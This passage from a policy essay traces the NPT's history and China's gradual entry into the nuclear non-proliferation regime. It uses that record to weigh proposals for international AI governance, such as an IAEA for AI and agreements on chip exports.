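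The statistical evidence on whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons is mixed. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that the most sensitive kinds of help, such as technology for making bomb fuel, made countries more likely to acquire weapons. But Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or get the bomb. Although the programmes gave them technical skills, they also made secret weapons work easier to notice and sanctions more damaging. These findings are compatible if the danger comes mainly from a few sensitive technologies, which suppliers could have withheld while sharing the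 rest.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was narrower still. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wanted to stop all nuclear tests, but a complete ban would have needed inspectors to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The three countries therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Most countries soon signed. France and China refused because they were still developing their weapons. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

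Several things had changed since 1946 to make this possible. Both superpowers now had large arsenals, and the treaty didn't require either to disarm first or admit inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Both had also begun to fear the spread of the bomb to more countries, and Vermeer thinks any agreement between rivals needs a shared fear. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. An agreement to stop newcomers required them to give up little and preserved their lead over everyone else.

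### What the NPT asks of each side

Ireland had proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, but the Soviet Union would not accept an American plan for a NATO nuclear force with West German participation. After Washington dropped the plan, the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for firmer promises on peaceful use and disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and its main provisions are these:

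| Article | Who it applies to | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| I | The nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. |
| II | All other members | They may not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. |
| III | Non-nuclear members, and all exporters | Non-nuclear members must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. All members must require safeguards when they export nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states. |
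| IV | All members | They have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others must cooperate. |
| VI | All members | They must negotiate "in good faith" to end the arms race and to disarm. |
| IX | All states | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. |
| X | Any member | It may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". |

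The other articles cover peaceful nuclear explosions (an idea governments later abandoned), regional nuclear-free zones, and procedures such as the review conference held every five years.

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently limits nuclear-weapon status to the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only by giving up its weapons or promising not to build them. India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, objecting that the treaty allowed five arsenals while forbidding all others. Pakistan would not sign while India stayed out. Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its weapons, also stayed out.

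The non-nuclear members' side of the bargain is also more precise, because they make a definite promise that inspectors check. The five give up little under Article I, since they had few reasons to hand out their weapons, and Article VI sets no deadline for them to disarm. When the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. Complaints about this have come up at review conferences ever since.

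Articles IV and X together create another weakness. A member can comply fully with the treaty while building uranium enrichment plants, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. It can then give three months' notice and leave with the skills and equipment it has acquired. The notice gives other governments a warning, but the treaty doesn't specify any penalty for leaving.

Suppliers tried to close some of these gaps outside the treaty. In 1974 a group of exporters published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under safeguards. After India's test, seven countries began a second, broader effort, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed on common export controls in 1977. The seven included both superpowers and France, which still refused to join the NPT. Washington and Moscow could therefore get France's help with the part of the treaty that mattered most to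 them without waiting for it to accept the whole treaty. But many countries outside the group resented the controls, because Article IV had promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### Membership and the forecasts

The NPT entered into force in March 1970 with 46 members and had 91 by the first review conference in 1975. Many of the states that mattered most joined much later. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling the six warheads it had secretly built. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined in the following years and gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Argentina and Brazil, which had both earlier shown an interest in the bomb, joined in 1995 and 1998.

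The treaty was due to last 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, after the United States had lobbied governments all over the world. American officials arranged for Pacific island leaders to travel to New York to vote.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The usual total of 191 members still includes North Korea, because the other members have never settled its status. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, the five that the treaty recognises plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

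In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might be able to build it by the 1970s. Robichaud cites research tracing the warning to a secret study by Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

McNamara's list was more accurate than people usually think. Of the countries on it, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, but India exploded a device the next year and South Africa built weapons later, so half the list eventually built a nuclear device. Officials failed to foresee how many capable countries would choose not to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. Since 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea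 have joined the countries that have built them.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. But members have come close. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. Some of Iraq's work took place next to buildings that inspectors visited.

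### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

The low number of nuclear states does not by itself show that the NPT worked, because countries chose whether to join. Ireland did not want a bomb and probably would not have built one without the treaty. South Korea was exploring a weapon in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. Both are members that never built a bomb, but only South Korea's restraint can be credited to the treaty, and only in part, because American pressure also contributed.

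CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is so hard to measure. Of 13 quantitative studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Countries that sought the bomb usually did so in secret, so researchers disagree about when programmes began and ended. Because there have been few such countries, changing a few dates can alter a study's conclusion.

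In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join the NPT. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then paired very similar observations, each of one country in one year, so that every pair had one member and one non-member. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, nearly a sixfold difference. Members were also less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

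But matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that goal. If such governments also tend to stay out of the treaty, the comparison credits the treaty with an effect that comes from differing intentions. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far and notes that any hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse its result. It also says the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify, because nobody can rerun history without the treaty or assign membership at random. The NPT probably restrained some countries, but the sixfold figure could easily be too high.

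Other causes certainly contributed. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He gives more weight to American and Soviet security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against having the bomb. The treaty and the norm probably strengthened each other. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) tests this with data on members' weapons programmes and finds that states are more likely to comply when the regime has had few recent violations. If Kaplow is right, a treaty can start with weak support and gain strength as its record improves, but it can also unravel if several members cheat in quick succession.

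The history is therefore evidence against Ellwood's claim that rules must have everyone's support from the start, but holdouts can still be dangerous. Of the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty opened, India and Pakistan did so without joining, North Korea tested its first weapon after leaving, and South Africa joined only after disarming. The treaty restrained some of the countries that accepted it but did not directly restrain those that refused.

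A country that stays out of an AI agreement may also do more damage than one that stayed out of the nuclear rules. India's bomb gave Pakistan a reason to want one, and the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad, but each buyer still needed years of work and a large industrial effort. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model supplies every country at once, so there might not be decades to bring the remaining countries into an AI agreement.

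### The regime in 2026

Before New START expired in February 2026, President Putin offered to respect its central limits for another year, but President Trump declined and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

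Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

The NPT still has its members, but they can't agree on much. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May without a final document, the third review conference in a row to fail this way. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward. A major reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its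 nuclear facilities.

The attacks matter to the bargain because the facilities were under IAEA safeguards. Iran and several other states argued that two nuclear-armed countries had broken international law by attacking a country without nuclear weapons. Many others wanted the conference to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. If a member hides nuclear work, inspections reassure others less than the treaty promises. But governments have less reason to show inspectors where their nuclear sites are if those sites can still be attacked, which was one of the Soviet Union's fears in 1946.

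Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, although Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor was under safeguards. The treaty survived and later gained many members. Predictions of its collapse date back to its first review conference in 1975, after which the CIA judged that little could make the treaty more effective. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the last three failures on a single regional dispute, which suggests that members still agree on more than the lack of final documents implies. Viet, however, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use, the three main parts of the bargain.

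Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when it rejected a plan that would have let the United States keep its weapons until the plan's last stage.

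## China outside and inside the nuclear regime

A nuclear-armed China stayed outside the NPT for the treaty's first 22 years and has belonged to it for the 34 years since. This history is the closest thing to a test of what happens when rules for a dangerous technology start without China and include it later. The evidence is uneven, though, because much of what the United States knows about Chinese nuclear exports is still secret.

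### Rules written without China, and partly because of it

The People's Republic could not take part for most of the years when governments were writing the nuclear rules. The rival Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat at the UN until October 1971 and signed the NPT in China's name in 1968. Sha Zukang, who later became China's chief arms control negotiator, recalled in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that Beijing's attitude was "Why should we join?", since other countries had concluded these agreements before China joined the UN.

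Beijing disliked the terms as well. In September 1963, a month after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called it "a huge swindle" in a conversation with Kenyan visitors. The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963) records his argument. He said the three governments already had the data they needed from atmospheric tests, so they gave up little by stopping them. They could still test underground, build more weapons and supply their allies. Countries without the bomb, he argued, would sign away their right to one and remain exposed to "nuclear blackmail".

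He was largely right about what the treaty allowed, but he did not mention that China was 13 months away from its own first test, which it carried out in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964. The Americans certainly had China in mind. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's bomb programme, but he was not interested.

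China's test then gave other governments a stronger reason to negotiate the NPT. President Johnson set up a committee on proliferation within weeks, and in January 1965 it urged him to make a treaty a higher priority. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, asked for guarantees against Chinese nuclear attack and argued that these might make an Indian bomb unnecessary. One proposal would have tied the guarantees to the NPT, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. India never got a guarantee that satisfied it.

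China stayed outside the early nuclear regime partly by its own choice. Including it in 1963 would have meant asking it to abandon a bomb it had nearly finished. By 1968, joining would have required China to give up much less, because the NPT's cut-off date gave it the same privileged status as the other four nuclear powers. Beijing still refused, and it spent more than two decades denouncing the treaty as unfair, hypocritical and discriminatory (Gill, 2010, *China and Nuclear Arms Control*). When Ellwood spoke in 2023, China already had capable AI developers, so his invitation resembles an offer of membership in 1968 more than one in 1963.

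### Help for Pakistan's bomb

The most serious charge against China from its years outside the treaty is that it helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. The two countries shared a rival in India, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since 1965. In documents collected by the National Security Archive (2004), the US embassy reported in December 1982 that Chinese officials would not give an "unequivocal answer" when asked whether they were helping Pakistan make a nuclear explosive. Six months later, according to the same collection, the State Department concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce bomb fuel and possibly design a weapon.

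Physical evidence turned up in Libya, which gave up its own weapons programme in late 2003. American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the bomb designs that Libya had obtained from Pakistan. In *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress, Kan (2015) writes that the design was reportedly for a compact bomb that China tested in 1966. In 2004, the National Security Archive still described the extent of official Chinese help as "conjectural".

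A. Q. Khan, whose network made the sale to Libya, alleged that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium (enough for two bombs) and 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that, in exchange, Pakistan helped with China's struggling enrichment programme and eventually with a plant at Hanzhong. The Libyan find supports Khan's claim about the blueprint, but there is no comparable public evidence for the uranium. He also had a motive to spread the blame, since Pakistan had put him under house arrest for his own sales. Two former American bomb designers have claimed that China tested a Pakistani weapon in 1990. China denies ever helping another country build the bomb.

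If Khan's date is right, China made these transfers 11 years after it took its UN seat and about four years after Deng Xiaoping began opening the economy, so neither change was enough to prevent them. But China had not yet joined the IAEA or the NPT, and the transfers broke no treaty. Joining the NPT might not have stopped China anyway. The United States had helped to write the treaty, yet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it waived its sanctions on Pakistan indefinitely, as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. Both governments put Pakistan's usefulness against a rival ahead of non-proliferation.

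### Joining, 1984 to 2004

China took 20 years to join the main nuclear bodies and agreements.

| Date | What China joined | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | IAEA | Membership, after which it volunteered civilian facilities for safeguards |
| March 1992 | NPT | Not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports |
| September 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (signed but never ratified) | To end all nuclear test explosions |
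| October 1997 | Zangger Committee, the exporters who keep the NPT's "trigger list" | To sell the listed items only under safeguards |
| May 2004 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | To sell only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, apart from the recognised nuclear powers |

Only the test ban limited China's own weapons, while the other commitments mostly concerned its exports. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), China in 2002 became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to complete the domestic procedures for an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. Such protocols require much less of those five than of other states.

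### Why China changed course

Reform and opening best explains why the change began. Deng's plans required a lot of electricity, some of it from nuclear reactors, and China wanted foreign technology to build them. Sha said that Chinese officials at first saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for rich countries but came to value it because it helped them bring their nuclear industry up to standard. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) emphasises diplomacy more than economics. China had opposed the treaty as a champion of the Third World against the superpowers, but after the Cold War, arms control became a useful way for a rising China to deal with the other major powers.

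Concern for its image may explain why China joined the NPT when it did. The killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 had left the government isolated. In June 1991, France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. China announced that August that it would join too.

American pressure and inducements explain many of the later steps. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress blocked sales of American reactors until a president could certify that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. No president did so until 1997, when American reactor companies were lobbying hard for access to the Chinese market. Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) argues that American diplomacy played an essential and lasting role in changing Chinese policy, alongside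 China's own foreign policy goals and its growing expertise.

This expertise came from a new community of Chinese diplomats, scientists and officers who worked on arms control full-time and met foreign counterparts often. Sha, one of these diplomats, says he changed his government's position at the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. By his account, he had worked with the American envoy Thomas Graham for almost three years towards an indefinite extension, but when he arrived in New York, he learned that his government had decided to support only 25 years. He argued that many developing countries friendly to China were sponsoring the indefinite extension, that a 25-year limit would give states a date by which to prepare their own weapons, and that opposing the sponsors would achieve nothing because they already had a majority.

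Sha told this story 21 years later, with himself as the hero, and he gets the dates of China's accession to both the IAEA and the NPT wrong. But his story suggests that participation had changed what some Chinese officials wanted. It is weaker evidence that participation had changed what the government wanted, because two of his three arguments were about China's standing and a vote it could not win.

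The test ban is harder to explain by pressure or payment alone. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes the talks as the first major multilateral disarmament negotiation that China took part in from beginning to end. In October 1993, on the day of one of its own nuclear tests, China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996. It raised concerns during the talks that on-site inspections could be abused, and it accepted a final text that did not entirely satisfy it. By Sha's count, China had carried out only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so stopping preserved an American advantage. Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that material rewards and threats cannot account for the decision, and that China signed largely to avoid the disgrace of standing almost alone against a popular treaty.

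Johnston's explanation supports including China, since disapproval has more force inside a negotiation than outside it. But China also shaped this treaty from the start, whereas others had written the NPT without it. If helping to draft the treaty made China more willing to accept limits, as the GovAI workshop participants expected for AI, then China may be less committed to rules it joins after others have written them than to rules it helps write.

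### Promises and exports after 1992

China's conduct after joining the NPT was better than what Khan described from the early 1980s, but it was still not good. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which centrifuges use to enrich uranium, for a plant without safeguards. When the Washington Times reported the sale in February 1996, China's foreign ministry replied that China had never transferred equipment for making nuclear weapons to any country. A ministry spokesman later called the report one of the CIA's mistakes. That May, after American protests, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility without safeguards. American officials testified that the promise covered future sales of ring magnets.

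The Wisconsin Project's *China* lists dozens of such statements from 1981 to 1997. The list comes from a speech by a congressman who opposed the Clinton administration's policy, so the selection is hostile, but the quotations show how little Beijing would admit. At a summit in October 1997, American officials said they had a written, confidential assurance that China would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Four days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman said, "The question of assurance does not exist."

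Whether China kept its May 1996 promise is disputed, even within American government records. The CIA told Congress that China was the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. The following year, the administration certified that it had no direct evidence of transfers to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since the promise. The certification, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's statement, opened a large market to American companies. Leaked intercepts suggested that a Chinese state company was still making deals with Pakistan months after the promise, but did not show whether it delivered anything.

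The evidence on missiles is firmer. In 2000, after eight years of deliberation, the US government determined that Chinese organisations had supplied Pakistan with complete M-11 short-range missiles. The NPT does not cover missiles, but China had first promised in late 1991 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporters that it did not belong to. Washington waived the sanctions that resulted from its finding in return for another promise, and within months a Chinese company had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts. China applied to join the group in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

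China gave up nuclear sales to Iran that the NPT allowed, so membership in the treaty alone cannot explain the decision. In the early 1990s, China had agreed to sell Iran two power reactors, which would have been under safeguards. It suspended the sale in 1995. At a summit in 1997, China promised to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Clinton agreed to put the 1985 reactor agreement into effect. By 2001 the CIA had stopped reporting that China appeared to be keeping this promise, and Kan describes later cases in which Chinese companies allegedly sold Iran parts and materials for enrichment.

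China's later reactor sales to Pakistan led to a dispute over the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma on 5 May 2004, just before the group decided on China's membership. The group exempted the reactor from its rules because the contract came first. China later agreed to build Chashma 3 and 4 and said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them too. American officials called the new reactors inconsistent with China's obligations to the group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) records that China and Pakistan notified the IAEA and asked it to apply safeguards, so the sales did not break the NPT.

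China could also point to its critics' own record. In 2008 the United States pressed the group to exempt India, which was still outside the NPT, and the group agreed. Sha complained that Washington had led the world in condemning India's 1998 tests and then begun nuclear cooperation with it. That does not excuse the Chashma contracts, but exceptions for one country's friends make it harder to hold another country to the rules.

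Over these decades the allegations changed from bomb designs and weapons-grade uranium to components, often sold by companies that Beijing may not have fully controlled. In 2004 the head of US military intelligence testified that "in some cases" the Chinese government did not know about the nuclear and missile dealings with Pakistan and Iran, which implies that in others it did. China wrote its export controls into law, hosted talks on North Korea's weapons and voted for UN sanctions against both North Korea and Iran. But in 2014 a State Department official called China's economy the "primary source of supply" of high technology and materials for programmes in those two countries.

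### China's own arsenal

Joining the NPT did not require China to limit the number of its weapons, and China has not done so. Gill thought in 2010 that a large and rapid build-up was unlikely. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China now has about 620 warheads, roughly three times the Pentagon's figure for 2020. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. American forecasts have not always been reliable. A 1984 intelligence study projected more than 800 by 1994, which is more than China is estimated to have now. Even 1,000 would be about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

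China has also become less open. It has not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the IAEA since 2017. In February 2026 the United States accused it of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China called the accusation groundless. American officials later estimated the explosion's yield at the equivalent of ten tons of TNT. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the American official who repeated the accusation in October, also argued that the test ban's monitoring system cannot verify a complete ban. If he is right about the monitoring, outsiders may never be able to determine whether the test took place.

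China has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind the American and Russian ones for it to join talks on limits (The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026)). It held one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Its position may be softening. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that the Chinese would ask him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their build-up. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said soon afterwards that the conditions for formal three-way disarmament talks did not yet exist (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)).

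### Did membership change China?

Defenders of early inclusion can argue that membership gradually changed China's behavior by creating officials with a stake in the rules, exposing China to criticism it cared about, and leading it to adopt export laws it had lacked. If this process had started in 1971 rather than 1984, Chinese officials might have refused to help Khan, or at least have had to break a treaty to do so.

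Sceptics can argue that China joined the nuclear regime only once it had its weapons and the rules worked in its favour. It then made promises when it wanted something from Washington, interpreted them narrowly and broke some. On this view, earlier membership would have given China a say in the rules before it intended to follow them.

The timing of the changes partly supports the sceptics. If membership were the main cause, China's export practices should have improved steadily after 1984 and 1992, whatever Washington was offering. In Kan's chronology, however, many of the changes came just before summits. China issued its nuclear export regulations in September 1997, a month before Clinton met President Jiang Zemin. It published its missile controls in August 2002 and its controls on biological exports that October, shortly before Jiang met President Bush. But a summit can also speed up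 a measure that officials already want, and only Chinese government records could show which of these measures had support before the Americans asked for them.

France, like China, joined the treaty late. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but it drastically slowed the work in 1978, 14 years before joining. At the time of the slowdown, it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and was under heavy American pressure. This suggests that a narrow agreement on exports, backed by a powerful partner, can restrain a country that rejects the wider treaty. China did not belong to the group then, and it had no comparable commitment when, according to Khan, it was supplying Pakistan.

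Another test of whether restraint has become Chinese policy is whether it lasts when relations with Washington are bad. Restraint that depended on American rewards should fade once the rewards stop. The evidence so far is mixed. China passed a new export control law in 2020, during a trade war with the United States, but it has also stopped its plutonium reports and broken off arms control talks. A documented return to supplying bomb designs or weapons-grade uranium would count strongly against the idea that membership changed Chinese policy.

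The record suggests that including China helped most when it came with specific commitments and something China wanted in return. Inclusion did much less to restrain China's own arsenal, which the NPT had never limited. The case for earlier inclusion is strongest for transfers that nobody can reverse. Better export controls in the 1990s could not take back the bomb design that reached Libya, and published model weights cannot be recalled either.

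## What an AI agreement would offer China and ask of it

The NPT's cut-off date put China among the five privileged nuclear powers and excluded India. An AI agreement on the nuclear model would also need a dividing line, and Ellwood's comparison leaves open which side China would be on. China could be a recognised AI power that helps keep dangerous systems from everyone else, or one of the countries denied them.

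China could be one of the treaty's strongest supporters or its main opponent, depending on whether the treaty recognises it as an AI power. As a recognised power, it would gain from strict rules and an early cut-off for recognition, because both would preserve its lead over the countries behind it. If it were excluded, it would lose each time the rules tightened. Its best responses would then be to delay the talks, build its own chips, and win over other excluded countries by offering them the AI that members withhold.

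Who counts as an AI power is harder to settle than who counted as a nuclear power. AI capability rises gradually and the frontier keeps moving, so no single event like a nuclear explosion marks when a country qualifies. A strict definition would make the United States the only AI power, and a slightly looser one would add China.

### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI two weeks before Ellwood spoke. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for attempts to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. Once a project passed a certain level of capability or compute, an international authority could inspect it, require audits and restrict how the developer deployed the system. They did not say which countries would belong,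 but they wanted the authority to leave some matters to national governments, such as what an AI may say. That would make the authority easier for Beijing to accept, because China censors its companies' models and would not want foreigners to judge how it does so.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recount in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They object that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Such rules would also avoid the question of China's rank, because a standard for medical AI, for example, can be written without a list of recognised powers.

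Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates for UN secretary-general, came closer to giving China a role. In September 2026 she told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she thought that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future and that Trump and Xi should cooperate rather than compete. She admitted that paralysis in the UN Security Council was a problem but did not commit to changing the five members that hold a veto, which are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. The IAEA refers serious violations to the Security Council, so if an AI agency copied this procedure, China and the United States could each veto any punishment by the Council.

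Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) contains the most detailed plan for such an agency. Its International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and share AI's benefits. The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States and its partners were then forming. The institutes would test the same models, agree on the best methods and turn those into common standards. The agency would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised, and would inspect data centres only much later. Belfield points out that the IAEA's safeguards also covered only research reactors and small power reactors at first.

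Belfield saw an advantage in having every major AI country in one forum, because none could then undercut the others on safety. But he expected an agency of American allies without China, because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. He didn't claim that the agency would work better without China.

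### Designs that begin with American allies

Belfield pairs his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant with its standards. The agreement would need active help from only five chip-producing places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. New chips also make old ones obsolete so quickly that a country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

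Belfield thinks it would be unfair to call this more hostile to China than existing policy. The export controls of 2024 denied China advanced chips, while his agreement would offer them in return for verified safety rules. But to qualify, China would have to take part in an agency that he expects to exclude it. The agency would have to either admit China or certify a non-member against standards it had no say in. China long denounced the NPT even though the treaty gave it a privileged place. It would have more reason to object to rules that others wrote and that put it at a disadvantage.

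O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took his title from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech and proposed a package of three commitments. Members would

- regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes;
- share its benefits, especially with poorer members;
- keep non-members from undermining the first two commitments, mainly by restricting exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

The benefits could include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. The recipient countries would help design the scheme. O'Keefe warns that a member might collect chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The NPT has the same weakness because it allows members to withdraw.

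The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws, and those that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware. O'Keefe left open whether non-democracies could join. He added that if China built an independent chip industry, the framework would be "seriously weakened" unless it let China in.

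This gives Beijing a reason to wait. As Chinese chips improve, China loses less by being excluded and the members lose more by its absence, so China can expect better terms later. The members have a reason to settle early, because China will concede the most for their chips while it still needs them. Meituan's model of June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips, suggests that the members' advantage is already shrinking, though one model does not show that China can supply its whole industry.

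Under both proposals, allied democracies would agree on rules before offering China membership. The proposals are fairer than the NPT in one respect, because all members would follow the same safety standards. But if China stayed out, its position would be much like India's before 2008, when nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rules. India won that exemption with help from the United States, which saw it as a counterweight to China, and China would have no similar backer.

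### Designs that could make China a leading member

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) compares several ways to govern AI with military uses. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager call one of them "NPT+". It combines a non-proliferation regime, which states enforce themselves, with norms for how states may use the technology. They think it is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also note that intrusive IAEA monitoring falls mostly on regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything similar.

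China's history fits this account, since its nuclear commitments mostly concerned exports and never capped its arsenal. Of these designs that go beyond standards, NPT+ would require China to give up the least if it counted as one of the leading powers, because it could continue to develop AI.

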